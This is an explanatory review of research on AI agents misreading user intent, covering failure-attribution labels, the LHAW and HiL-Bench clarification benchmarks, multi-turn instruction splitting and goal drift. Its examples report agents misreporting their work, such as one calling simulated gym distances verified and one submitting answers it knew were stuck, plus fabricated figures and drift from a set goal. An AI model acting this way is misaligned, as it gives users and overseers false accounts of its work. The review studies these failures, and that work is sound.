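In November 2026, Wang, Wen and colleagues published a closer reading of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. Of these, 88 come from Who&When, a public collection of failures on questions that require research or calculation. For each run, the annotator looked for the earliest fault that led to the final failure. In the Who&When runs, this fault occurred a median of 18% of the way through. The symptom was the point where the agents delivered the faulty output or the run ended, and the median gap between fault and symptom was 67% of the run.

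The agents often had enough information to notice their mistakes. In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), something in the trajectory contradicted the mistake before the failure. The agents acted on this evidence in 7 of those runs, acknowledged it but carried on in 19, and never mentioned it in 41. One checking agent, asked about several gyms, noted that its distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Even when an agent or tool flagged a problem, no response fully removed the error. The agents typically changed their next action but kept the belief that had caused the mistake.

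Only 4 of the 95 faults came from a defective brief. Some of these seem to overlap with a group of 10 runs in which a managing agent gave its team a garbled or substituted version of the task. In those runs, the person's request may have been sound, but the team worked on something the person had not asked for. To the person, this is very close to misread intent, whether the manager misunderstood the request or merely copied it badly. Wang, Wen and colleagues do not separately count cases in which an agent misunderstood a sound brief, but these would mostly fall among the 40 wrong decisions or the 10 misread or ignored observations.

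The share of failures that seem to involve instructions depends heavily on whether a label describes a failure's origin or its symptom. The annotator also assigned symptoms from an existing list, and "disobey task specification" applied to 49 of the 95 runs. The origins of those 49 failures included 23 wrong decisions, 15 fabrications and 5 failures of coordination. An agent that invents a figure hasn't done what the task required, but it may have understood the task perfectly.

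A language model, Claude, did all of the annotation, and there is no figure for how often it agrees with people on causes. For timing, the 88 Who&When runs already had human labels marking the decisive step, meaning the one whose correction would have avoided the failure. The step Claude marked as the origin was within one step of the human label in 59% of these runs. It was earlier than the human label in 37 runs and later in 11. Some difference is expected, because the decisive step may come after the first fault. The timing of late symptoms is also uncertain. In about half of the 29 runs by one system, Magentic-One, the harness supplied the final answer after a content filter had stopped the coordinating agent, so the end of the run does not necessarily mark when the original fault became visible.

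### How far to trust the labels

Broad labels are more reliable than narrow ones, and misread intent is a narrow label. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, two model judges sorted 6,967 mistakes into ten families and 88 finer categories. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.66 for the family but only 0.30 for the category. A judge may recognise a reasoning error fairly well but still be unreliable at telling whether the agent misread the person or the computer.

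Models are also poor at finding where a run went wrong. On the same data, the best of six leading models identified the first mistake in 27% of software-engineering runs and 32% of computer-use runs, whereas two human annotators agreed on the step with a kappa of 0.73. In *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), people marked the root cause in 1,140 failed runs, and the best automatic method found the exact step in 24.1% of them.

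A judge can score well on a benchmark without diagnosing the failures. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined benchmarks in which researchers insert an error into a run and ask a judge to find it. A simple word-based classifier that read each step in isolation found the faulty step in all 311 runs of one agent system, while GPT-4.1 found it in 58.8%. The inserted errors had left traces in the wording, so the classifier could find them without comparing the step with the rest of the run. On a set of failures that agents had produced themselves, a similar classifier found 20.0% of the faulty steps and GPT-4.1 found 54.5%. Xu and Gao did not audit HORIZON, whose failures arose naturally, but a judge could take a similar shortcut there. Without reading the runs, it could match 94.9% of the robot-arm labels by calling every failure a planning error.

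Zhao and colleagues have the best-supported timing labels. Two people checked every failed run, agreeing with a kappa of 0.83 on causes and at least 0.94 on the three time points, using a weighted kappa for the time points that gives credit for near misses. However, both people started from the same draft by Claude Opus 4.6, which probably made them agree more than if they had labelled the runs from scratch.

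### More time for one mistake

If errors start early, misreadings can do more harm on longer tasks without becoming more frequent. Suppose an agent misreads the request at step 7 and nobody checks its work until the end. On a 10-step task it takes three more steps in the wrong direction, and on a 100-step task it takes 93. Each run contains one misreading and counts as one failure, so the success rates would be the same, but the person loses far more time on the longer task and may have far more to undo.

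Errors in general do spread this way. In the runs studied for *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, 58% of mistakes in the first third of a run were new rather than consequences of earlier ones, compared with 39% in the last third. Agents failed the task 69.5% of the time after a first mistake. Zhang and colleagues found a median of 48 recorded steps between the root cause and the end of a run, and more than 100 in 28.4% of runs.

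Misreadings of intent may last longer than other errors because agents seldom get feedback that reveals them. Software-engineering agents solved 72% of the tasks on which they had made a mistake, against 19% for computer-use agents, and the researchers attribute the difference to the error messages and failing tests that software provides. Such feedback exposes broken code, but it would not have shown the agent that built a working infinite scroll that the developer wanted page links. None of these studies measured how long misreadings last compared with other errors, so this is a conjecture.

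Recording the earliest fault in each run explains some of the early timing, but probably not all of it. If k faults fell at random points in a run, the median position of the first would be 1 − 0.5^(1/k) of the way through the run, which is 0.50 for one fault, 0.29 for two and 0.21 for three. A median of 0.18 would require between three and four faults per run, but Wang, Wen and colleagues recorded a second independent fault in only 34 of their 95 runs.

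Failed runs also keep getting longer after the error, which makes the error look earlier as a fraction of the whole run. In Zhao and colleagues' data, agents that started repairing the wrong problem continued for a median of 21 steps after recovery had become impossible. The step 7 figure doesn't depend on what happened afterwards, but it comes from tasks of limited size. It can't show whether a task ten times as long would bring new misreadings at step 70 or step 200, when the agent reaches parts of the request it has not yet had to interpret. In about 43% of the failed runs behind *Locating Hidden Failures*, the trouble built up gradually, with no single turning point.

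## Removing information from tasks agents can already do: LHAW and HiL-Bench

Labels depend on somebody's judgement of why a run failed. An experiment can avoid much of that judgement by taking a task that agents already complete, deleting a detail from the request and running the agents again. The work is no harder, so if success falls, the missing detail is the likely cause. Two benchmarks from the data company Scale AI take this approach, LHAW (Pu and colleagues, February 2026) and HiL-Bench, short for Human-in-Loop Benchmark (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, April 2026). Success falls steeply in both, and most agents recover only part of the loss when they can ask questions. Neither benchmark varies task length, but both include requests with several missing details, and longer requests probably have more of them.

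The drop in performance means different things depending on whether the agent can ask questions. If it can't ask and no reader could guess the missing detail, the request is defective, and the drop shows only how much the detail mattered. If the agent can ask but guesses instead and builds the wrong thing, that is reasonable evidence that it misread the user's intent.

### How LHAW takes details out

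LHAW starts with a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, which reads the complete request and lists the pieces of information that could be removed. The model assigns each piece to one of four types (goal, constraint, input or context) and scores it 0, 0.5 or 1 on two scales. Criticality is how badly the task would go if the agent used the wrong value, and guessability is how easily the agent could recover the right one. They combine into a priority:

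priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

The exact name of an output file has a guessability of 0, because someone has to tell the agent what it is. An input file scores 0.5, because the agent could find it by listing the folder.

The model then rewrites the request without one or two of the pieces. Pu and colleagues deleted the pieces for the benchmark itself, but on one set of office tasks they also tried replacing them with vague wording, such as "a specific shade of blue" for an exact colour code. Gemini 3 Flash, acting as the agent, solved 29.6% of the requests after deletion and 19.2% after the vague rewording. Pu and colleagues suggest that agents tend to guess confidently when they read a phrase like "the file", but may notice when something is missing.

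Deletion gives uneven results. In one spreadsheet task, the agent has to centre all values horizontally in their cells. The shortened version asks it to make sure that all values "are in their cells", which makes no sense. In another, the agent has to work out each employee's earnings from attendance records and salary rates. With that instruction deleted, the request still names both files and asks for a column headed "Total Earnings", so a careful reader could reconstruct the rest.

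The researchers classify each shortened request, or variant, by having an agent attempt it three times and comparing the end states, meaning which of the task's checkpoints the agent passed. A variant is outcome-critical if every run fails and the end states differ, divergent if only some runs succeed, and benign if all do. When every run fails and ends in the same state, a model judge decides whether the agent completed the request as worded. If it did, the deletion has created a new task and the researchers discard the variant. Of 233 candidates from the office tasks, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 were divergent, 15 were benign and 18 were new tasks.

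Discarding new tasks is sensible, but it may also remove some of the misreadings that matter most in practice. The agent that built infinite scroll competently and completely carried out one reading of an ambiguous request. If it had done so three times in a row, a judge with only the request as a guide might well have called it a new task.

Pu and colleagues applied the method to three existing benchmarks and kept 285 variants. The success rates below are pass@3, averaged over the models they tested.

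| Source of tasks | Variants (tasks) | Complete request | Details removed | Removed, but agent can ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas: using outside data sources and services | 100 (100) | 96% | 44% | 73% |
| SWE-Bench Pro: fixing reported problems in real code | 100 (75) | 91% | 73% | 79% |
| TheAgentCompany: office work in a simulated company | 85 (13) | 66% | 30% | 37% |

Pu and colleagues kept tasks from MCP-Atlas and SWE-Bench Pro only if each of three reference models could solve them, with no information removed, in at least one of three attempts. In TheAgentCompany, only 7 of the 33 candidate tasks had any full success, so they instead kept 13 on which agents passed at least half of the checkpoints on average. Failures on those 13 tasks are therefore more likely to be unrelated to the missing detail.

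The type of missing information also mattered. On MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 11 of the 12 cases (92%) that lacked context, such as the meaning of a jargon term or a business rule, compared with 37–42% for the other three types. The sample is small, but the result is plausible because models know a lot of jargon and cannot know a particular person's filename.

### One missing detail or two

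The MCP-Atlas results come closest to showing how missing details compound, because some task variants lack one detail and others lack two. Opus 4.5 solved all the complete tasks and 60.5% of those missing one detail. It solved 38.7% of those missing two, compared with the 36.6% (0.605²) expected if each missing detail independently reduced the chance of success by the same proportion.

| Model | Complete | One missing | Two missing | Two missing, predicted |
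|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 60.5% | 38.7% | 36.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 50.0% | 43.5% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 44.7% | 40.3% | 20.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 44.7% | 35.5% | 23.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 52.6% | 38.7% | 29.8% |

Opus 4.5 is the exception. With two details missing, GPT-5.2 did twice as well as predicted, and the five models averaged 39%, against a prediction of 27%. The second missing detail seems to have lowered most models' scores much less than the first.

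The close match for Opus 4.5 could easily be luck, because the samples are small. The percentages correspond to 38 variants with one detail missing and 62 with two, so Opus 4.5's 60.5% is 23 successes out of 38. The 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 45% to 74%, and squaring those bounds gives a predicted success rate of 20% to 55% with two details missing.

Each variant also comes from a different task, so the results don't compare the same request with one and two details missing. If an agent can recover nearly any detail from its surroundings in some tasks and none in others, deleting a second detail will lower its score little further. An agent that could fill every gap in half of the tasks and none in the other half would score 50% whether one detail was missing or two. Zhao's mixture of tasks with different half-lives made METR's hazard appear to fall for much the same reason.

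The choice of variants also distorts the pattern. Pu and colleagues generated 666 variants from MCP-Atlas and sampled 100 of them to a quota of 50 outcome-critical, 30 divergent and 20 benign, so the overall success rate partly reflects the quota. For example, an agent might fail 10% of variants with one detail missing and 19% of those with two, as independence implies. If the researchers kept every failure but only one success in nine, the success rates in the sample would be 50% and 32%. Squaring 50% gives an expected rate of 25% for two missing details, so the second would look less harmful than it was. For GPT-5.2, this kind of selection could raise the expected rate from 20% to about 29% at most, still well short of 40.3%.

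So a second gap probably does some harm, but for most of these models it does less than it would if the gaps' effects were independent. This is evidence about the number of gaps in a request rather than the amount of work in the task.

### What agents recover by asking

In another set of runs, agents had a tool for asking a simulated user questions. GPT-4.1 played the user. It saw both versions of the request and the deleted pieces, and was told to reveal only what had been removed. On MCP-Atlas, Opus 4.5 asked in 73% of its runs and its score recovered from 47% to 78%, while GPT-5.2 asked in 97% and went from 42% to 74%. On SWE-Bench Pro, Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of runs and gained nothing, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

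When agents could ask questions, missing two details was hardly worse than missing one. Opus 4.5 solved 74% of the MCP-Atlas tasks with one detail missing and 81% with two, and three of the other four models also did slightly better with two. One explanation is that a single question could recover both details. In MCP-Atlas runs where they asked anything, the models other than GPT-5.2 averaged only about 1.1 questions, and the simulated user would answer several parts of a question at once. Agents may also notice more easily that a request is incomplete when two details are missing.

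These gains would probably be smaller in ordinary use. Agents with the tool also received a notice that the task might be missing critical information and that an automatic grader would look for exact answers, and people rarely warn an agent that their request may be incomplete.

GPT-5.2's scores on SWE-Bench Pro probably also overstate how much asking helped. It solved 88% of the complete tasks, 69% after the deletions and 91% when it could ask questions. Without the tool, it failed all 31 outcome-critical variants and passed all 69 of the others. A split this clean suggests that GPT-5.2's own runs determined how the variants were classified. If so, the 69% follows from the quota, and some of the 31 failures were bad luck, so a few would have succeeded on a second try without any questions. Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of the same 31 variants without asking questions.

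Pu and colleagues take the incomplete recovery elsewhere as a sign that ambiguity "can cascade into downstream failures once execution begins". That may happen, but a simpler explanation is that agents may fail because they never get the missing detail, either because they don't ask or because they ask badly aimed questions. Opus 4.5 did not ask in 27% of its MCP-Atlas runs. Among the 50 runs in which it asked and still failed, a model judge found badly aimed questions in 68%.

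How often an agent asks questions depends heavily on what it is told about the user. Pu and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 that the user was waiting in a live session to answer, and it asked 266 questions in 300 runs. When told the user was a busy executive, it asked 124, and its average progress through the checkpoints was about 9 points lower. It was somewhat selective, asking about once per run on outcome-critical variants with the waiting user and about once every five runs on benign variants with the executive.

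### Gaps that appear only during the work

LHAW deletes words from the request, so a careful reader has some chance of spotting the gap before starting. HiL-Bench places many of its gaps where an agent can find them only after starting work. It has 300 tasks, half from SWE-Bench Pro and half from BIRD, a collection of questions that an agent answers by writing SQL database queries. Human annotators rewrote each task, and where necessary its code or database, to create three to five gaps.

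About 42% of the gaps are missing values. For example, a question about motor racing asks for the number of quick pit stops, but the database has no threshold for "quick". Another 36% are ambiguous requests, such as a filter for countries in the Middle East, a region people would define differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a question about northern California schools that names southern ones.

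The phrase "overall rating" seems clear until an agent opens the database and finds seven similar rating columns. To test how much noticing such gaps depends on seeing the database, Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the questions and a way to ask for clarification, but no database access. It asked about 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it had access. The drop was smallest for contradictions, which are often visible in the question itself.

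This result shows that, on these tasks, an agent meets new chances to misread a request as it gets deeper into the work, which the timing of labelled errors could not settle. Opus 4.6 could hardly have asked at the start about most of the gaps it found. A longer task that takes an agent through more files and tables may therefore contain more gaps, even if the request is no longer. How many more is unknown, because every task in HiL-Bench has between three and five gaps.

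The gaps also had to be impossible to guess. Annotators rejected any gap whose answer was a common default, such as three retries or port 8080, and any whose answer an agent could find in the code, the tests or the data. No gap's answer was allowed to reveal another's.

Trinh and colleagues ran each model under three conditions: with the gaps and nobody to ask, with every answer supplied in advance, and with the gaps and a tool for asking a person. They kept a task only if reference models passed it at most 5% of the time in the first condition and at least one model came close to 90% in the second. Another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, plays the person and compares each question with the list of gaps. If the question targets one of them, it returns the answer. Otherwise it replies "irrelevant question". A broad question gets no answer, and a question that covers several gaps gets the answer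 to at most one, so models can't use the shortcut that LHAW allowed.

### Ask-F1 and the main results

An agent could find every gap by asking about everything, which would make it useless as an assistant. HiL-Bench therefore scores questions on two measures. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a real gap, and recall is the share of the gaps that the agent asks about successfully. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean:

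Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean of precision and recall stays close to the lower of the two. An agent that resolves four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has 80% recall and 8% precision, so its Ask-F1 is only 14.5%.

| Model | All answers supplied | Can ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database queries** | | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
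| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| **Software engineering** | | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |

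The first two columns show pass@3. Every model lost at least 51 points when it had to find the gaps itself, and none reached 10% on software tasks. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models have such extensive knowledge of ordinary software practice that they fill a gap with a common pattern and continue without asking, whereas an undefined business term in a database is easier to recognize as something to ask about.

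The size of these drops is weak evidence of how often agents misread requests in general, because the researchers removed every task that agents could pass by guessing. An agent that did not ask was therefore bound to fail. In everyday work, three retries would often be fine.

### The chance of catching every gap

A HiL-Bench task needs all of its gaps filled, so a moderate recall can lead to a very low success rate. A rough calculation shows how much of the collapse this could explain. Let r be a model's recall, n the average number of gaps per task (3.99 for database tasks and 3.55 for software) and s its success rate when it has all the answers. If the model catches each gap independently with probability r, then

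P(success in one attempt) = s × rⁿ

and the chance of at least one success in three independent attempts is 1 − (1 − s × rⁿ)³. For Opus 4.6 on database tasks, rⁿ is 0.612 to the power 3.99, or about 14%. Multiplying by 0.907 gives 13% for one attempt and 34% for three.

| Model | Database: predicted | Database: observed | Software: predicted | Software: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34% | 39% | 5% | 9% |
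| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29% | 35% | 7% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.7% | 17% | 2% | 1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.1% | 5% | 1% | 2% |

The calculation assumes that all gaps are equally easy to notice and that an agent that obtains every answer does as well as one that had them from the start. It also uses a pass@3 figure for s, which is higher than the success rate of a single attempt would be. Even so, it comes within about six points of the result in seven of the eight cases, including all four on software. We therefore need no special explanation for why success on software is so much lower than recall.

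The clear exception is GPT-5.4 on database tasks. It scored 17%, but its predicted score would be only 3% even if every task had the minimum of three gaps. It asked an average of 1.7 questions per database task, and about half of them hit a gap, so it typically resolved fewer than one gap out of four. To score 17%, it must have asked several good questions on some tasks and almost none on others. If it caught one gap, it was much more likely to catch the rest. GPT-5.3-Codex's 5% on database tasks is also many times the predicted 0.1%, but this may be partly luck, because the selection rule allowed about that much success without any questions.

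How often an agent catches every gap in a long task depends heavily on whether it catches them independently. At a recall of 61%, an agent that catches each gap independently will catch both of two gaps 37% of the time, all of four 14% of the time and all of eight 2% of the time. This rate would fall more slowly for an agent whose successes cluster, as GPT-5.4's seem to. Trinh and colleagues could test this by comparing their three-gap and five-gap tasks, but they report only averages. A fuller test would vary task length and the number of gaps separately.

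### Is knowing when to ask a capability?

Trinh and colleagues conclude that "judgment, not raw capability, is the binding constraint". The full-information condition partly supports this. The models could write the queries and could get the missing information, but they still failed. Most of these failures do not count as capability failures, because the agent had not understood the task correctly.

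Being more willing to ask would not necessarily have improved the models' results, because they may also lack the skills to recognize when a question is needed. Opus 4.6 lost most of its recall when it couldn't inspect the databases, so noticing a gap depends on exploring well, and an agent that reads a schema carelessly will miss the ambiguity in it. The agent also has to distinguish gaps that require a question from those it could fill by searching further.

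*HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, May 2026), a follow-up from the same group, helps distinguish agents that are reluctant to ask from those that can't tell what is missing. It ran HiL-Bench tasks in commercial coding tools, then changed only the instructions and the means of asking. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, went from 7% to 53% when the new instructions said that it must ask and would fail otherwise, and it asked 4.7 questions per run instead of 0.5. The model was not retrained, so GPT-5.5 could already recognise many of the gaps but had not been acting on them. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, improved only from 3% to 15% with its best set of changes. It often decided that it could infer the answer from the code, and it responded better to a rule against such inferences than to a general order to ask.

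Much of Codex's problem was therefore a tendency that a paragraph of text could change. But the paragraph also spared the agent part of the judgment, because it stated that gaps existed and that asking was the way to pass. The strictest version even barred the agent from relying on answers that the code implied. An agent following that rule in an ordinary project would ask its user about things it could have looked up. Even with this help, every tool's success rate stayed well below its rate with all the answers supplied.

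Trinh and colleagues also trained an open model, Qwen3 32B, on 120 tasks of one kind. They rewarded it with 0.3 points for each question that identified a gap, plus the share of gaps found by the end, and deducted 0.1 for each wasted question. After training, the model asked better questions and passed more often on 30 unseen tasks of the same kind. It also improved on the other kind, though by less, which they take as evidence that it learned to detect uncertainty it could not resolve.

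Every task in HiL-Bench has at least three gaps, and under that reward a question has positive expected value if it has more than a 25% chance of hitting one. A model could therefore improve a good deal just by learning that requests in this setting are always incomplete, and that simpler lesson would also transfer. Precision rose along with recall, so the trained model learned something about what to ask, but testing it on tasks with no gaps would show whether it had also learned when not to ask.

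Trinh and colleagues also used a model judge to sort more than 3,600 failed runs, with one category for failures of reasoning and another for wrong objectives and invented facts. For GPT-5.4 on database tasks, with the asking tool available, the judge recorded 96 failures of reasoning, mostly wrong beliefs, and 21 of the other kind. In one run with a wrong objective, GPT-5.4 had to find mentorship badges but dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for badges of any sort. Yet most of the failures in both categories must have involved missing information that GPT-5.4 never obtained, since it solved 86% of the tasks when it had all the answers. Evidently, a judge reading the record classifies a wrong guess about what the person meant as faulty reasoning. The low counts of misread intent in labelled failures elsewhere may be underestimates for the same reason.

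The judge's results provide less evidence about Claude. Trinh and colleagues report that in 45% of its failures in the second category, Opus 4.6 recognised that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. That is nine of 20 runs, all from the condition in which it had nobody to ask. With a person available, the figure was eight of 20, which is more informative because the agent could have asked for help.

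### Newer models

Agents have become much better at this since April. In early December 2026, Meta's Muse Wonder ranked first on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page, passing 80% of tasks with the asking tool, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 at 77% and Grok 4.7 at 76%. GPT-5.4 passed 10% and GPT-6 Astra 65%. These scores may not be comparable with the paper's, because Opus 4.6 scores 38% on the page and 24% in the paper, with no explanation of the difference.

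Scores have not improved steadily with each release. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 35%, down from 42% for Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32%, down from 40% for GPT-5.5. With margins of about six points either way, these may not be real declines, but they show no improvement. This partly supports treating the habit of asking as separate from general ability. Scale also publishes 200 of the 300 tasks, and since training on such tasks works, some of the later gains may come from practice on this kind of problem.

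Tasks with complete instructions have become easy for the leading agents. The best agent on Scale Labs' *Leaderboards* page in October 2026 had solved 99.4% of the full SWE-Bench Pro V2, a newer version of the benchmark that supplied half of HiL-Bench's tasks. If agents rarely fail when instructions are complete, missing information will account for a larger share of their remaining failures, even as they get better at noticing it.

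The ranking uses pass@3, so a model that scores 80% also misses more gaps than its score suggests. If the attempts were independent, Muse Wonder would succeed about 41% of the time on a single attempt, and a user normally gets only one. By the same arithmetic as before, it would catch roughly four gaps in five.

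## Instructions given over many turns

In LHAW and HiL-Bench, an agent that doesn't ask for a missing detail never gets it. In ordinary conversation, people often supply the detail a few messages later. Length here means the number of turns. Models do much worse when information is spread over several messages than when it comes in one, and a large part of the loss appears with only two messages.

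A model in a long conversation may commit early to a guess about what the person wants, overlook an earlier instruction that is still in its context, or fail to update when the person changes their mind. Sticking to a guess after the person has supplied the missing detail is a misreading. Overlooking an instruction usually isn't, because the model understood it earlier. Failing to update is a misreading if the model takes a new message as an addition when the person meant it as a replacement.

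### Splitting one instruction into several messages

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces called shards. In one maths problem, the task is to work out how long Jay needs to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. The first shard contains only the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later shards mention his sister, the hourly rate, the target and the melting.

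GPT-4o-mini plays the user and reveals at most one shard per turn, choosing the one that best fits the conversation and lightly rewording it. The model under test can answer, ask a question or discuss the problem, and nobody tells it that more information is coming. The conversation ends when the model answers correctly or the shards run out.

The experiment used 600 instructions for writing Python functions, database queries, software commands, table captions and summaries, and for solving maths problems. Fifteen models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, attempted each one ten times in each main condition, producing more than 200,000 conversations. They wrote answers in a chat and did not work as agents. Splitting the instructions over several turns lowered the models' scores by an average of 39% relative to the complete versions, and every model's score fell by at least a third.

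A drop like this could simply mean that the shards had lost or garbled some detail. Laban and colleagues therefore also put all the shards into one message as a bulleted list, and models kept 95.1% of their original performance. The information is the same in both versions, so the loss must come from its arrival over several turns, with the model's own replies in between. They tried two further conditions on four of the tasks:

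| Condition | What the model receives | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | The original instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| Concat | All shards in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Sharded | One shard per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Snowball | A new shard each turn, plus all earlier ones | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| Recap | One shard per message, then a final message with all of them | 66.5 | 76.6 |

If anything, the scoring favours the split versions. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) note in the final version of the paper that a model gets credit for its best answer in a conversation, so it may have several tries at a split instruction but only one at a complete one. Long context isn't the explanation either, since no task needed more than 20,000 tokens and most fitted within 8,000.

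### Lower reliability

Laban and colleagues divide the loss into lower aptitude and higher unreliability. They define aptitude as the 90th percentile of a model's scores over ten runs of the same instruction, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Splitting the instructions lowered aptitude by 16% and raised unreliability by 112%. Unreliability was still around 30 points with the temperature set to zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output.

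These measures need some care on tasks marked right or wrong. If a model goes from ten successes in ten runs to six, its aptitude stays at 100 and its unreliability rises from 0 to 100, so almost any moderate fall in success will look like lost reliability. The result still shows that models could solve most of the tasks with split instructions in some conversations, which is evidence against a simple lack of skill. It doesn't show whether the models misread the instructions or made ordinary mistakes in the bad runs.

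### Two messages or eight

To see whether more turns do more harm, Laban and colleagues took 31 instructions and divided each into anything from two to eight shards. The content stayed the same, so only the number of messages changed. Unreliability, in points, was as follows:

| Number of shards | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19 | 49 | 46 | 65 | 65 | 62 | 68 | 71 |
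| GPT-4o-mini | 32 | 45 | 65 | 58 | 53 | 59 | 56 | 56 |

They conclude that the number of pieces matters little once there are at least two. That fits GPT-4o-mini, whose unreliability levels off after three pieces, but GPT-4o's rises by 22 points between two pieces and eight. The test covered only two older models and 31 instructions, which were more complex than average, so the effect of additional turns is still uncertain.

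The number of turns alone can't explain the drop in performance, because splitting a translation task over several turns did no harm. Each message added two sentences to a German document, and the model could translate them without revising what it had already written. GPT-4o scored 35.9 when it received the whole document at once and 40.9 when the sentences were spread over several turns. Laban and colleagues expect performance to drop most when each new piece of information changes the entire answer.

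### Committing early to a guess

For example, a model that has been told Jay's hourly rate and target but not yet that some snowballs melt can reasonably answer three hours. With the melting, Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour and needs five hours. The first answer becomes a misreading only if the model keeps leaving out the melting after the person has mentioned it.

Models did score lower when they answered early. On the Python and maths tasks, they averaged 30.9 when their first answer came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. Laban and colleagues didn't control when models answered, so the instructions that led a model to answer early may also have been harder. Three of the 15 models, including DeepSeek-R1, did somewhat worse when they waited until the last fifth than when they answered slightly sooner.

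The answers also suggest that models carry early guesses into later attempts. On most of the tasks where Laban and colleagues measured length, answers grew with each attempt, and even correct Python programs were 27% longer after a split instruction than after a complete one. The recap condition is better evidence. Its last message contains every shard and states that the earlier solutions were wrong, yet GPT-4o scored 14 points lower than when it saw the same list with no prior conversation. Forgetting can hardly explain the drop, since the last message contains the whole request. The earlier exchange, with its failed answers, must cause part of it.

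Two later papers tried to remove that harm. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2026) describes training that rewards a model for holding back when it can't yet answer, which raised scores on split instructions from 62.6% to 75.1%. *MT-OSC* (2026) condenses the conversation history without changing the model, which narrowed the gap across 13 models.

An early answer isn't always premature, though. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) labels each turn of 423 split conversations by whether the person has said enough yet. Human reviewers of an earlier draft found that some supposedly essential details only confirmed what a reader would assume anyway, so a model that had guessed the usual default was already right.

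### Is the drop a failure to read intent?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that it is. They write the probability of a response R to a conversation C as a sum over the intents I that the person might have:

P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) × P(I | C)

The term P(I | C) describes how the model interprets what the user wants, and P(R | I) describes how well it can act on a given interpretation. On this account, a long conversation makes the interpretation worse but doesn't reduce the model's ability to act on it.

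One experiment added a mediator, a model that rewrites the conversation as one complete request before the assistant answers. Averaged over four tasks, GPT-5.2 scored about 91% on complete instructions, 48.5% on instructions split over several turns, and 72.6% on split instructions with the mediator. The mediator also recovered about 60% of the losses for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking. A memory tool that retrieves facts from earlier turns raised GPT-4o-mini's score only from 53.6% to 56.5%. The models seem to have had the facts available but not combined them into the right request.

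The mediator clarifies intent, but it also keeps the assistant from seeing its own earlier answers, so some of the gain may come from removing those answers. Liu and colleagues also gave the mediator rules learned from a few failed conversations, such as that a user who hasn't approved a solution isn't satisfied with it. In Laban's simulation, a correct answer ends the conversation, so another message always means the last answer was wrong. Outside the simulation, a user who sends another message may have moved on to the next request.

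Liu and colleagues also claim that larger models and better training can't close the gap, because people leave out information that the model needs. That may be true in the middle of a conversation, but by the end the simulated user has revealed everything, and the single-message control shows that this information is enough. Training also works. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to behave in a split conversation as they do when they see everything at once, and the models then reached 92–100% of their single-message performance.

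Commercial models have improved more slowly. Laban's team retested the six tasks on models from GPT-5 onward and found that the average loss had shrunk only from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some models lost just 10–20% on Python tasks. The retest dates from February 2026, before the large gains on HiL-Bench, so the newest models may well lose less.

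### Losing sight of a goal that is still in view

Goal-drift experiments give an agent a clear instruction and test whether it keeps following it. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, which holds the agent's standing instructions, sets a goal such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. At each step, which represents three months, the agent buys and sells stocks. The low-emission stocks and the profitable ones are separate groups, so the agent has to choose between reducing emissions and making a profit.

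The pressure to change course comes from news of competitors' success, emails from dissatisfied clients and staff, and distracting technical questions. An agent that has strayed from its goal also sees news praising its new strategy. None of these messages contains an instruction to change the goal.

To score drift, Arike and colleagues compare the share of the available budget that the agent invests in line with its goal, φₑ, with the share it invests in a run without pressure, φ_b:

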